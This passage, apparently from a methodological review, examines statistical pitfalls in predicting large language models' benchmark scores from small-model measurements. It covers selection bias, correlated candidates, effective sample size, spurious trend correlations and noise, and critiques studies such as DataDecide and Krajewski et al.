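Gong and colleagues analyze the case where every pair of candidates has the same correlation ρ. Each candidate is then the sum of a part shared by all candidates and a separate part whose size is proportional to √(1 − ρ). Luck in the shared part raises or lowers every candidate's correlation with the target score together, so only luck in the separate parts can make one candidate beat the others. At ρ = 0.8, √(1 − ρ) is about 0.45, so the noise that can affect which candidate wins is less than half what it would be if the candidates were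 uncorrelated.

With 12 units and 20 useless candidates, the chance that at least one is significant falls from 64% if the candidates are independent to about 22% if they are correlated with each other at 0.8. The median best correlation with the outcome falls from 0.61 to about 0.45. Both lower figures are close to those for five independent candidates, so counting every candidate the staff tried can overstate the selection bias.

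But when one of these similar candidates passes by luck, several others are likely to pass too, because the same chance variation affects them all. The staff might take the agreement as confirmation, although ten versions of the same measurement on the same 12 recipes provide little more evidence than one.

### Why searches on large test sets do less harm

In *Winning by Peeking*, Zhang and Zhao (2026) measured selection bias in their own work. They had built Orcetra, a program that tries many machine-learning models on a table of data and returns the best. It seemed to beat two established competitors, winning on 57% of 513 datasets. But it had scored every candidate on the test data and reported the highest score, while the competitors used the test data only once. On the datasets they reran after correcting this and other faults, Orcetra's win rate fell from 59% to 34%.

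Most of that drop occurred because Orcetra had used more computing time than its rivals. The selection rule alone accounted for 4.8 percentage points of the win rate. To measure the bias in the scores themselves, Zhang and Zhao went back through the searches on 58 datasets. After each number of candidates, they compared the best test score so far with the test score of the model they would have picked using separate validation data. The average gap was 0.11 accuracy points after 2 candidates, 0.13 after 10 and 0.27 after 80.

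They had expected more. If K equally good candidates have independent errors with standard deviation σ, the best score exceeds the true accuracy by roughly

σ × √(2 ln K)

or a little less. For a typical test set of 6,000 rows and an accuracy of 75%, σ is 0.56 points. Assuming about 40 candidates, Zhang and Zhao calculated a bound of 1.30 points, almost five times the largest gap they found. They attribute the difference mainly to the shared test rows. If a test set happens to contain easy rows, every candidate's score goes up and the leader gains no advantage. On two thirds of the datasets, the gap was exactly zero, because the validation data and the test data favoured the same model.

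The comparison makes the bound look slightly worse than it is, because the bound measures how far the best score exceeds the average candidate's true accuracy, whereas the 0.27 is measured against a candidate that was already well chosen. Few of the searches reached 80 candidates, so the last point on the curve partly reflects shorter searches. Neither problem casts much doubt on the main finding that the bias was real, grew with the number of candidates and stayed small.

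*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) gives another reason to worry less about reusing large test sets. ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, has 50,000 images for checking models. Even a standard bound that ignores similarity between models guarantees, with 95% probability, that about 257,000 models of typical accuracy could all be scored to within one percentage point, provided that nobody chose them by looking at earlier results. Real models also resemble one another. Pairs drawn from 66 ImageNet models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images on average, compared with the 62% expected if their mistakes were independent.

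Neither result is very reassuring for the invented laboratory. Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so it is about 22 times larger with 12 cases than with 6,000. Mania and colleagues describe the error from choosing among k models fixed in advance, tested on n cases, as being of the order of √(ln k / n). This is 0.016 for 257,000 models and 50,000 images, but 0.50 for 20 candidates and 12 units. The comparison is only rough because the formula is for accuracies rather than correlations. If people use earlier results to decide which candidates to combine, as in the index built from 20 flipped measurements, the error can be as large as the order of √(k/n), which is more than 1 for the laboratory.

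The number of benchmark questions and the number of models are both sample sizes, and they are easy to confuse. Each of the laboratory's 12 large models may answer 6,000 questions, which makes its target score precise, but the correlation is still calculated from only 12 points.

### A useless winner or an overstated one

Suppose instead that one of the 20 measurements has a true correlation of 0.3 and the other 19 have none. The informative measurement will rank first in only about one search in seven, and in the other six the laboratory will select an uninformative one. When the informative measurement does rank first, its sample correlation averages about 0.65, more than twice the true value.

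These harms are separate and need different corrections. If the winning predictor is useless, staff should discard it and leave the forecast for the thirteenth recipe unchanged. If it is overstated, they should keep it but lower their estimate of its strength, which moves the forecast to 56 rather than the laboratory's 63.

Lukacs, Burnham and Anderson (2010), in *Model selection bias and Freedman's paradox*, simulated stepwise selection, which adds and removes variables one at a time according to their p-values. With 40 rows of data and 20 useless variables, the 95% confidence intervals for the selected variables contained the true value of zero only 42% of the time. They used a lenient p-value cutoff of 0.15. With a cutoff of 0.05, the figure would be 0%, because a variable passes that cutoff only if its 95% interval excludes zero.

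In a second simulation, Lukacs and colleagues gave one variable a weak real effect of 0.05 and added seven with no effect. When stepwise selection kept the weak variable, its estimated effect averaged 0.168, more than three times the true value, because of the same significance filter that inflates a single measurement. They stress that most ways of picking a single best model from a small sample, not just stepwise selection, would inflate estimates in much the same way.

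A search works better when the pool contains a strongly correlated measurement. If one of the laboratory's measurements had a true correlation of 0.7 and the other 19 had none, the laboratory would select the strong one about 65% of the time, with an average sample correlation of about 0.76. Both harms would be much smaller. But, as with a single measurement, the laboratory can tell little from the size of the selected correlation about which kind of pool it searched.

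## How much evidence do a dozen models contain?

The calculations so far have assumed that the invented laboratory's 12 units are independent. Suppose the staff think 12 points are too few, so they save each small model at five stages of its training and plot 60 points. Each small model's five checkpoints come from one training run and have to be paired with the same large model's target score, so the staff learn only slightly more about the same 12 recipes.

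Other collections have the same problem, though less obviously. Models of different sizes often share a training recipe, and models from one developer usually share data and methods. Ruan and colleagues' 77 models, for example, came from only 21 families. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) uses "family" for models that share central parts of their training recipe.

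### Counting points that resemble one another

The effective sample size is the number of independent observations that would estimate an average as precisely as the actual, correlated ones. If n observations come in groups of m, and any two in the same group have a correlation of ρ, it is

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If the correlation between checkpoints from the same run is 0.9, the laboratory's 60 points are equivalent to 60/4.6, or about 13, independent points. Saving more checkpoints per run would hardly help, because the effective sample size can never exceed 12/0.9, or 13.3. Any correlation above about 0.25 will pass a standard significance test that treats the 60 points as independent. A useless measurement would pass about 40% of the time, instead of the nominal 5%, even without a search through candidates.

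Strictly, the formula applies to averages. For a correlation between two unrelated quantities, ρ becomes the product of their within-group correlations, so grouping reduces the evidence only if both quantities are similar within groups. In the laboratory's case, the target score is identical within each group, so its within-group correlation is 1 and the product is still 0.9.

*Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) applies the same idea to five language models that voted on whether software packages involved cryptography. Their votes had a correlation of about 0.52, so the five models were equivalent to roughly 1.6 independent voters. Some of that correlation must come from models agreeing on the right answer, so it overstates how often they make the same mistakes.

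*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two of the 349 models on one leaderboard both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random guessing. Agreement was 6.6 percentage points higher for models from the same company and 7.6 points higher for models with the same base architecture, and it was also higher among more accurate models. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports strongly correlated errors among 15 models that estimated unfamiliar quantities, but models from the same family were not distinguishably more alike than others.

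For a forecaster, the difference between families matters more than the overall level of agreement. A correlation compares each model with the average of all of them, so it removes strengths and weaknesses that every model shares but keeps those that only one family shares. The evidence on mistakes suggests a modest family resemblance on individual questions, though total scores may show more. *PhyloLM* (2024) reconstructs family trees of language models from the text they produce and uses distances on the tree to predict benchmark scores.

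The choice of unit can change a study's conclusion. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed 96 model configurations with scores on all 12 benchmarks. Some were the same model with a different reasoning setting. Zhu had predicted that adjusting for release date would reduce one general factor's share of the benchmarks' common variation by at least 15 percentage points. When each configuration counted separately, the drop was 14.9 points and the prediction failed. When each of the 89 underlying models counted once, the drop was 24.1 points and the prediction passed. Zhu kept configurations as the main unit and reported a failure. The 95% interval around the 14.9-point drop ran from −5.3 to 32.7 points, so the data could hardly show whether the true drop reached 15 points.

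A mixed model, which gives each group its own baseline, can recover some of the lost information. In one simulation in *SEMMS with Random Effects* (2026), 50 subjects supplied 20 observations each. These 1,000 observations gave a method that ignored the grouping about as much information as 67 independent observations, but gave a method that modelled the grouping nearly as much as 1,000. *AI Cartography* (2026) uses a mixed model to estimate how benchmark scores rise with model size, with contributors and architectures among the groups. This helps predict differences within a family, such as how much a larger version will improve. A forecast for a new family depends on differences between families, so it is still limited by the number of families in the data.

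### When both quantities rise over time

Suppose a forecaster without a laboratory collects 12 public models released over several years. Nearly everything about these models has improved over that time, including the early measurement and the target score. If the measurement and the score each have a correlation of 0.9 with release date and are otherwise unrelated, their correlation with each other will be about 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. Training compute can produce the same effect.

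Yule (1926), in *Why do we Sometimes get Nonsense-Correlations between Time-Series?*, noted that the share of English marriages held in the Church of England and the death rate both fell between 1866 and 1911. Their correlation over the 46 years was 0.95, more than six standard errors from zero by the usual formula. Yule thought it absurd to connect the two, and was dissatisfied with the standard explanation that both depended on time. The usual formula assumes that each year's value is independent of the one before, but both series changed gradually. Yule compared this with looking at a short stretch of two long waves. The waves may be uncorrelated over a full cycle, but in most short stretches both are nearly straight lines, so their correlation is close to 1 or −1.

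Granger and Newbold (1974), in *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, measured how often the usual significance test gives false positives on unrelated series. They generated pairs of independent random walks, series in which each value is the previous one plus a random step. With 50 values in each series, the test at the 5% level found a significant relation 76% of the time. When they compared the changes from one value to the next instead of the levels, the rate fell to 8%. When they used five unrelated series to predict a sixth, the levels gave a significant result 96% of the time and seemed to explain 59% of the variation on average, compared with about 1% for the changes.

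They also quote a formula for the variance of the correlation between two unrelated series of length T:

var(r) = (1/T) × (1 + φφ*) / (1 − φφ*)

Here φ and φ* are the correlations between neighbouring values within each series. If both are 0.9 and T is 20, the average r² is 0.47, about the same as for three independent observations.

Longer series don't solve the problem if they are random walks. Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Nonsense rank correlations between independent random walks*, cite an earlier result that the variance of the ordinary correlation between two independent walks approaches about 0.241 as the walks get longer. Five independent observations of two unrelated variables would give roughly the same variance. Xie and Zhu prove that rank correlations, which use only the order of the values, don't converge to zero either, and that the variance of Spearman's approaches 0.222. The usual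 tests are designed for correlations whose variance shrinks to zero as the series grows, so with long enough series they give a significant result for almost every pair of independent random walks.

AI models' scores follow strong trends over time, although they aren't random walks. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.88 between release date and measured capability across 757 models. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, notes that models are not independent draws, because developers design each one to improve on its predecessors. In Krakauer's data, release date accounted for 47% of the variation in scores on GSM8K and 72% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. Release date alone would therefore give the two benchmarks a correlation of √(0.47 × 0.72), or 0.58, which is just enough for statistical significance with 12 models.

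Removing the shared trend leaves some of the correlation between benchmarks. After Krakauer subtracted a straight-line trend from five benchmarks, all ten correlations between them were still positive, averaging 0.71 across 19 models. The lowest, between GSM8K and GPQA Diamond, was 0.47. In a similar study by Kearns, described by Zhu, removing the effect of scale lowered the average correlation between test items from 0.64 to 0.48. *A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy* (2026) attributes roughly half of the agreement between its benchmarks to general capability. Benchmarks therefore seem to carry information about one another beyond the shared trend, but less than the raw correlations suggest.

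A correlation that comes entirely from a trend can still produce good forecasts while the trend lasts, but release date or compute alone would forecast just as well, so the early measurement adds nothing. It also will not distinguish two models released in the same month. The trend may have several causes. König and colleagues point out that newer models need less compute to reach a given score, which could reflect better designs or training data that increasingly resemble the benchmarks.

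The laboratory's own small models avoid most of this if they are all the same size and were trained at about the same time. A forecaster using public models can follow Granger and Newbold's advice and analyse both levels and changes. They mention a study of British consumption over only 16 years, from 1947 to 1962, in which the levels of two economic series appeared to explain 99% of the variation and their changes explained none.

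### Does a task's last improvement predict its next?

The 2022 blog post *Is AI Progress Impossible To Predict?* examined how language models' scores change with size, using published results for Gopher and Chinchilla, from DeepMind, and PaLM, from Google, on dozens of tasks. For each task, the post calculated the improvement from a small model to a medium one and from the medium model to a large one. It then fitted a straight line relating the two improvements across tasks. For Gopher, the second step was from 7 billion parameters to 280 billion.

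Large first improvements did not predict large second ones, although they should if some tasks respond more to scale than others. The correlation between the two improvements was close to zero for Gopher on two collections of tasks, BIG-bench and MMLU, and for the step from Gopher to Chinchilla. For PaLM on BIG-bench, the first improvement explained 4% of the variation in the second.

Noise is the obvious suspect, since many MMLU tasks have only about 100 questions, which makes the standard error of a 50% score 5 points. But noise alone should make the correlation negative. If the medium model gets lucky on a task, its first improvement looks too large and its second too small. This is regression to the mean. Suppose each task's true improvement is the same in both steps, and let k be the variance of true improvements across tasks divided by the noise variance of a single score. The expected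 correlation is then roughly

r = (k − 1) / (k + 2)

The correlation is −0.5 when there are no true differences between tasks (k = 0), and it is zero only when k is 1. The author made the same point with a simulation of 60 tasks, and thought it unlikely that persistence and noise would cancel exactly every time.

A mixture of noise and real persistence could easily explain one flat plot, even if the two don't cancel exactly. With 60 tasks, the standard error of a correlation near zero is 0.13, and any k between 0.4 and 2 gives an expected correlation within two standard errors of zero. Five flat plots are harder to explain this way, but three of them involve Gopher models, so they aren't five independent results. One commenter went further and argued that comparing 62 tasks on a single pair of models gives a sample of one, because splitting the tasks into individual questions wouldn't create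 thousands of independent cases. That seems too harsh, since tasks do differ, but quirks of a single training run can affect many of them at once.

The smallest Gopher models fit the noise explanation well. Their scores were close to chance, and their successive improvements were negatively correlated. For the larger models, some commenters preferred an S-curve explanation. If performance on each task rises rapidly over a limited range of model sizes, and that range differs unpredictably between tasks, a fortyfold increase in size can cover most of the rise. The first improvement would then be a poor predictor of the second, even with perfect measurements.

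The result also depends somewhat on how the scores are scaled. Converting Gopher's scores to log-odds, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%, left the correlation at zero. Another commenter found a much tighter relation using reductions in the logarithm of the error rate, but suspected the logarithm might have amplified the noise.

Later work has had more success predicting levels of performance, which is a different question. Ruan and colleagues used many models over a wide range of capability and found that several abilities that had seemed to appear suddenly followed smooth S-curves, which they could predict from models weaker than Llama-2 7B. They also predicted GPT-4's performance on agent tasks using only models weaker than GPT-3.5. This doesn't contradict the 2022 result, because it is easier to predict that a much more capable model will score higher than to predict which tasks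 will improve more than the rest. The later work is more relevant to a threshold forecast, which needs the level, but Lourie and colleagues found that only 39% of tasks scaled predictably, which is a reason for caution.

### How noise and a narrow range hide real relations

Random error in either quantity weakens the correlation between them. The reliability of a measurement is the share of its variance that reflects real differences between models, and

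observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of early measurement × reliability of target score)

Suppose one of the laboratory's measurements would have a correlation of 0.5 with the target score if the staff could measure it perfectly. The small models' true scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, and each measured score has a standard error of 2 points. The reliability is then 0.5, and the correlation falls to 0.35 even if the target score is exact. Testing more recipes won't raise the correlation, but using longer tests or averaging over several checkpoints can. The laboratory would therefore do better to use its 60 saved models for these averages than to plot each one separately.

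If the small model for the thirteenth recipe is measured as noisily as the earlier ones, 0.35 is the right correlation to use in its forecast. Using 0.5 would be a mistake unless the new measurement is less noisy.

A narrow range of models also lowers the correlation. If r is the correlation over a wide range, and u is the spread of the early measurement in the narrow sample divided by its spread in the wide one, the correlation in the narrow sample is

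r × u / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

A correlation of 0.8 over a wide range of models becomes 0.55 if the spread is half as large, and 0.32 if it is a quarter. A forecaster whose models span one order of magnitude of compute instead of four could see this drop. It probably explains why Lourie and colleagues found no trend on BoolQ until they looked at models with a wider range of loss. A narrow range makes the slope harder to estimate but, unlike noise in the early measurement, doesn't flatten the fitted line on average. A weak correlation among similar models is therefore poor evidence that the measurement would be useless across very different ones.

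Both biases counteract the inflation from selection, but they don't reliably cancel it. In the example, the correlation is 0.5 with perfect measurements and 0.35 with the actual, noisy ones. Significant results from 12 recipes would average about 0.69, well above both values. With 50 recipes, they would average about 0.41, which is too high for forecasting from noisy readings but lower than the correlation that better measurements would give. Noise also makes the laboratory more likely to miss the relation. With 12 recipes, it cuts the chance of a significant result from nearly 40% to about 20%.

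## How have researchers chosen early measurements, and do the choices hold at larger scale?

Research teams often compare candidate early measurements on a limited set of models and recommend the ones that do best. How much to trust a recommendation depends largely on whether the team then tested the measurement on models or benchmarks it hadn't used to choose it.

### Ranking training data in DataDecide

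DataDecide compares 25 training recipes using models with 4 million to 1 billion parameters. Magnusson and colleagues judged each recipe by the average score of three 1-billion-parameter models on ten multiple-choice tests. They trained three because scores vary by chance between runs. For some recipes, scores on most tests had a standard deviation of up to 2 points between runs that differed only in their random starting values and the order of the data.

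Twenty-five recipes make 300 pairs, so the 80% decision accuracy of the 150-million-parameter models means they ranked about 240 pairs correctly. This result involved hardly any search for a favorable test or model size. The small and large models took the same ten tests, and decision accuracy rose fairly steadily with compute, so 150 million parameters wasn't just a lucky choice.

The team tried eight versions of the scaling-law method, on up to 22 combinations of model sizes, and none gave better decisions for the same compute than ranking models of one size. Picking the best of many results usually makes a method look better than it is, so the failure to find any improvement is fairly convincing.

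The researchers had more success changing how they scored the small models. They compared five scores: accuracy, the probability of the correct answer, the total probability of all the listed answers, the correct answer's share of that total, and its lead over the most likely wrong answer. Each score also depends on the adjustment for answer length. They divided by the number of characters, which worked best on most of the tasks they looked at. They judged the scores by decision accuracy, with the large models' accuracy as the target. At most small sizes, the raw probability of the correct answer did at least as well as any other score, and on two programming tests it raised decision accuracy from about chance to 80%.

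Magnusson and colleagues chose and scored these measurements on the same 25 recipes, but luck can't explain decision accuracy as high as 80%. With 25 independent recipes, a useless measurement would get 50% of pairs right on average, with a standard deviation of about 7 points. The best of 15 unrelated useless measurements would typically reach about 62%, or about 69% if overlap between the recipes left only 12 independent ones. Luck could easily explain a gap of a few points between two good measurements, though.

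The best measurement also changed with scale. Once the small runs used more than about a tenth of the large models' compute, accuracy tended to work better than the raw probability of the correct answer, which sometimes became less reliable as compute increased. A forecaster who picked a measurement because it worked across a large gap in scale might therefore do worse with it across a small one.

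On two mathematics tests, decision accuracy stayed close to chance whichever score the team used for the small models. It rose above 80% only when they also replaced the large models' accuracy with the probability of the correct answer. That substitution may be good enough for choosing between datasets, but it doesn't help a forecaster who needs to know whether a system will get 65% of the problems right.

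### Choosing a measure of spread

Heineman and colleagues used the DataDecide models to study which benchmarks let small models rank recipes correctly. They assessed each benchmark by its signal-to-noise ratio. Signal is how widely different models' scores spread out, and noise is how much one model's score fluctuates between checkpoints near the end of training.

The team chose relative dispersion, the gap between the best and worst models divided by the average score, from 22 measures of spread listed in an appendix. The reported correlation of 0.791 is across benchmarks, not recipes. If these are the ten benchmarks that Magnusson and colleagues used, the 95% interval runs from about 0.32 to 0.95. The team didn't test relative dispersion on benchmarks or recipes that they hadn't used to choose it.

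Even so, selection probably added very little here. In the appendix, relative dispersion has an r² of 0.569, and the relative standard deviation, which many people would have tried first, has 0.566. A team that had chosen it in advance would have published nearly the same result. The paper's statement that many other measures behaved similarly is fair for 12 of the 22, with r² values from 0.42 to 0.57, but not for the whole pool, because eight measures fall below 0.1.

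The main text gives relative dispersion an r² of 0.626, which differs from 0.569 by nearly 20 times the gap between the two best measures. Other choices in the calculation, such as which benchmarks and model sizes to include, may therefore matter more than the measure of spread. The table also gives the Gini coefficient an r² of 0.09 and the relative mean pairwise distance 0.55. These should be equal, because the Gini coefficient is by the usual definition exactly half the relative mean pairwise distance, and halving a measure doesn't change its correlations. Perhaps the team calculated one of them differently, or one of the entries is a mistake.

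They chose their measure of noise for a different reason. They trained 20 additional billion-parameter models, varying the starting values in ten and the order of the data in the other ten. Across benchmarks, fluctuation over the last few checkpoints of a single run closely tracked both kinds of variation, with r² values of 0.82 and 0.86. They adopted this fluctuation as their measure because it requires no extra training. Choosing a measurement for that reason doesn't inflate its apparent accuracy, since the reason doesn't depend on how well the measurement performed in the sample.

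### Do good benchmarks stay good?

Heineman and colleagues tested the link between signal-to-noise ratio and decision accuracy only up to a billion parameters. For larger sizes they calculated only the ratio, taking noise from one family of models and signal from at least eight public models trained with similar compute. The table shows the ratio for five of their benchmarks.

| Benchmark | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 13 billion | 32 billion |
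|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 39.8 | 23.9 | 17.8 | 8.2 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 28.2 | 47.0 | 60.4 | 27.2 |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 14.5 | 3.4 | 7.5 | 5.2 |
| SocialIQA (social situations) | 8.7 | 5.2 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| Minerva MATH 500 (mathematics) | 0.9 | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.3 |

HellaSwag has the highest ratio at 1.5 billion parameters, but at 13 billion TriviaQA's ratio is more than three times HellaSwag's. The mathematics test looks useless at the smallest size but is better than SocialIQA at the two largest. Some of this movement must be chance, because the gap between the best and worst of about eight models is unstable. Most of the decline in HellaSwag's ratio probably isn't chance, since the ratio falls at every step and the benchmark's spread narrows as models improve. A benchmark chosen because it separates small models well may not separate large ones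 well.

### The 16 subtasks of MMLU

Heineman and colleagues ranked MMLU's 57 subject tests by signal-to-noise ratio, then added them to a subset one at a time, starting with the highest. A subset of 16 had a better ratio than the full benchmark and improved decision accuracy by 2.6 points. On a second benchmark, written by a language model, a subset of six subtasks improved decision accuracy by 5 points. For comparison, they added subtasks in random order and averaged ten runs.

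The sorting step didn't use agreement between small and large models, so it didn't directly select for high decision accuracy. But the team could see how decision accuracy changed as the subset grew, and they highlighted a size at which it was high. They reported no test on recipes that weren't used to choose the subset. A difference of 2.6 points is about eight of the 300 pairs, and a single recipe moving eight places in the small models' ranking could account for all eight.

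Their definition of decision accuracy also uses the same benchmark at both scales, so the 16 subtasks predict how the large models rank on those subtasks, not on MMLU. A forecaster predicting whether a system will reach some score on MMLU would still have to relate subtask results to MMLU scores.

An earlier audit offers some outside support for the method. It found 20 subtasks with errors in at least 5% of their questions, and ten of these were among the 20 subtasks with the lowest signal-to-noise ratios. But chance alone would put about seven there on average, and ten or more about 8% of the time.

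Their evidence for another change is stronger. They measured bits per byte, which is how poorly the model predicts the text of the correct answer, adjusted for length, instead of marking answers right or wrong. They made this one change on 30 benchmarks rather than searching for the option that worked best. Decision accuracy from 150 million to 1 billion parameters improved on 90% of the benchmarks, and the error in predicting a 13-billion-parameter model's results fell on 73%. As with the MMLU subset, though, the change affects the target as well as the early measurement, so even a good forecast of bits per byte still has to be converted into a forecast of accuracy.

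### Eighty measurements from worked solutions

Patel and colleagues built their 80 candidate measurements by giving a model an expert's worked solution and recording, at each word fragment, how well the model predicted the next one. A model that can't solve a problem may still predict the right steps well, so these measurements can distinguish models whose scores are all near zero.

Their main experiment compared 18 models with between 0.6 and 70 billion parameters on six difficult benchmarks in mathematics, science, programming and general academic knowledge. The best method combined all 80 measurements into a weighted sum and reached an average rank correlation of 0.81 with benchmark scores. Loss on ordinary web text reached 0.36 and the best single measurement reached 0.54, so much of the gain over web-text loss came from combining measurements.

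The test behind these figures was only partly held out. The benchmarks were new, but the 18 models included the 11 or so used to choose the weights. Models that do well on one mathematics competition usually do well on another, so a formula with 80 weights could partly fit which of those 11 models are strong and rank them correctly on the new benchmarks for that reason. Of the 153 pairs among the 18 models, only 21 consist of two models that were not used to choose the weights. The paper reports similar trends when fewer models are used to choose the weights, which makes this less of a worry, but a correlation for the unseen models alone would settle the question.

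In a second experiment, Patel and colleagues tried all 80 measurements on DataDecide's 25 recipes. The best reached a decision accuracy above 85% using about a hundred-thousandth of the large models' compute. According to the paper, matching that accuracy by testing small models on the benchmarks themselves would take roughly 10,000 times as much compute. The researchers chose and scored the winner on the same recipes. By the earlier calculation, the best of 80 useless measurements would typically reach about 67%, so the winner clearly has some predictive value. It is less certain how much better it is than its closest rivals. A different measurement usually won in the first experiment, and Patel and colleagues acknowledge that no single one is best everywhere.

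Their third experiment comes closest to a real forecast. They used only the checkpoints up to step 80,000 from one training run of a 7-billion-parameter model. They fitted curves to the earlier checkpoints, kept the measurement whose curve best predicted the later ones, and then forecast the model's accuracy at step 1.4 million, about 18 times as far into training. They did not use the final scores to choose the measurement. The typical error over ten benchmarks was 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for forecasts from loss and 5.5 for forecasts from compute.

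That is a good design, but it covers a single training run, and the average doesn't show how much accuracy varied across benchmarks. The chosen measurement gave the best forecast on five of the ten benchmarks. The paper describes its errors on the other five as comparable to those of the best alternative, which seems generous. On OpenBookQA, a science test, its forecast missed by 6.9 points, while the forecast from compute was almost exactly right. On ARC Easy, its forecast missed by 4.9 points, compared with 0.1 for the forecast from loss.

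### Validation sets selected for agreement

*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report from the Russian company Yandex, describes a search the company ran while developing a product. The team wanted to predict the best learning rate and batch size, two settings that control how training updates a model, for a model with 80 billion parameters. They trained models of about 5 and 10 billion parameters with various settings and looked for the lowest loss on text held out from the training data.

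A test at larger scale cast doubt on the predicted batch size, because halving it should not have helped if it was close to the best. Halving it significantly improved 10 of 59 benchmarks and significantly worsened one, at the 5% level without correcting for multiple comparisons. Chance alone would produce about three significant changes, so the improvement was probably real.

The team then ranked its models by loss and by average benchmark score, and compared the two rankings. Agreement was 42% when loss was measured on the held-out training text, 94% on a selected set of computer code, 93% on a set drawn from benchmarks and 87% on selected web pages.

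These numbers probably overstate how well the new sets will work on other models. Yandex chose the code because it agreed with programming benchmarks, and reported how well it agreed with average benchmark scores. If Yandex used the same models to choose the code and to measure the agreement, and the average included programming benchmarks, the 94% partly reflects how the code was chosen. The account of the comparison doesn't give the number of models or mention a test on models that weren't used to choose the code.

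The number of models matters. If agreement means the share of model pairs ranked in the same order, and there were only six models, a useless validation set would get at least 14 of the 15 pairs right about one time in 120. A search through 80 unrelated sets would find one that did so about half the time. With 20 models, the same search would almost never produce 94% by luck. With six models, the 42% would also be well within the range that chance produces around 50%.

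The change was still probably an improvement, because loss on text that resembles the benchmarks should be more relevant than loss on a general mixture, and three different kinds of text all did much better than the original. The team also averaged the predictions from several of the strongest sets rather than relying only on the best one. This raised the predicted learning rate from 5.1 × 10⁻⁴ to 8.2 × 10⁻⁴, with a standard deviation of 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ between sets.

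In a later experiment, the team trained the full-size design on 2 trillion tokens and got an average benchmark score of 69.1 with the new settings, compared with 68.6 with its baseline settings. Scores rose in mathematics and fell slightly in programming and reasoning. This is only a partial check, because the team didn't test the settings predicted from the original validation text, so the result can't show what the new validation sets contributed. At the predicted learning rate, training also became unstable in a way that the team hadn't seen in smaller models, and they had to add a correction.

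*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* also describes small-scale gains that did not hold in later tests. The team tried several ways of rewriting factual documents in short training runs. Several methods raised benchmark scores, but the gains were no longer significant when the team combined the methods, used the intended training set-up or moved to a larger scale. We would expect this after selecting the best results from small experiments. When longer training runs also disappointed, the team suggested another explanation: each useful fact had become rarer in a much larger body of text. They then rewrote far more of the documents, and a longer run that combined all their improvements to the data gained about 5 points on a test of factual knowledge. That supports their explanation, although selection could also have contributed to the earlier disappointing results.

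### Which benchmarks get forecast

Selecting benchmarks can make forecasts look better, just as selecting measurements can. If a forecaster drops every benchmark with an irregular trend and reports the average error on the rest, the forecasts will look accurate even if most benchmarks are unpredictable. Lourie and colleagues found smooth, predictable trends in only 18 of the 46 tasks they examined, so this kind of selection could exclude most of the tasks.

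A task that scales smoothly in one laboratory may not do so in another. Researchers compared ten tasks that appeared in both their main source and DataDecide, and highlighted three whose trends differed. On CommonsenseQA, scores went up and down as scale increased in one collection of models but followed a clean curve in the other. The collections differed in model design and the number of answer choices, among other details. A forecaster who keeps CommonsenseQA because of the clean curve might therefore find that the trend disappears in a new setup.

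The choice of validation text can reverse a conclusion about which training data is better. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama. When they measured loss on C4, the two groups followed the same trend on HellaSwag. When they measured loss on computer code, the models trained on C4 seemed much better for a given loss. On CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, switching the validation text changed which training data looked better.

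Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, reach a more optimistic conclusion. They ran 130 training experiments at Apple, with models of up to 17 billion parameters, and skipped loss altogether. Their formula goes straight from compute to accuracy:

−log Q = A / C^α

In the formula, Q is accuracy, rescaled so that random guessing scores zero, C is training compute, and A and α are constants fitted separately to each benchmark. The researchers fitted the formula to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and used it to predict accuracy for runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The error averaged about 2 percentage points over 12 benchmarks, ranging from 0.5 points on a science test to 5.6 on GSM8K.

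This held-out test shows that benchmark scores can be predictable over a moderate increase in scale. But the team still selected which benchmarks and runs to include. They picked 12 popular benchmarks, and for each fit they used only runs that scored at least 5 points above chance. When they trained models on C4 alone, only eight of the 12 benchmarks rose more than 10 points above chance, and they fitted the formula to those eight. These rules are sensible, and a forecaster could apply them before seeing any large model. But the 2-point error then applies to one way of training and to benchmarks on which small models already show clear progress.

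Differences in method help reconcile the two papers. Lourie and colleagues looked at a wide range of tasks in other people's experiments and asked how often a regular trend appeared. Krajewski and colleagues controlled the training themselves, chose established benchmarks and extrapolated by less than a factor of ten. A forecaster with a set-up like Krajewski's can reasonably hope for errors of a few points, but one starting with an arbitrary benchmark and a mixture of public models would first need to find out whether there is a trend at all.

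Their comparison of curve shapes also shows why a good fit is a poor basis for choosing a curve. On average across the benchmarks, a more flexible formula with six constants fitted the smaller runs better than the simple one, with an r² of 0.993 against 0.986, but its predictions for the larger runs were off by 2.0 points rather than 1.5. The simple formula's advantage is modest, though. Each formula predicts better on six of the 12 benchmarks, and the simple one comes out ahead because its worst errors are smaller.

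### Choosing by mechanism

Instead of trying many measurements, researchers can work out why scores are hard to predict and choose a measurement that avoids the problem. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2025) use five model families and 12 benchmarks to explain why scores on multiple-choice tests are hard to predict.

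The probability a language model gives to the correct answer tends to change smoothly with scale. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions also depends on the wrong answers, because the model gets a question right only if the correct answer is more probable than each of the listed wrong ones. Suppose a larger model raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.2 to 0.3. If the most likely wrong answer stays at 0.25, the model goes from wrong to right. If that wrong answer rises to 0.35, the model is still wrong. Predicting accuracy therefore requires predicting how the probabilities of a few specific wrong answers change. Schaeffer and colleagues show that each step in the calculation from raw probabilities to accuracy weakens the relation with scale.

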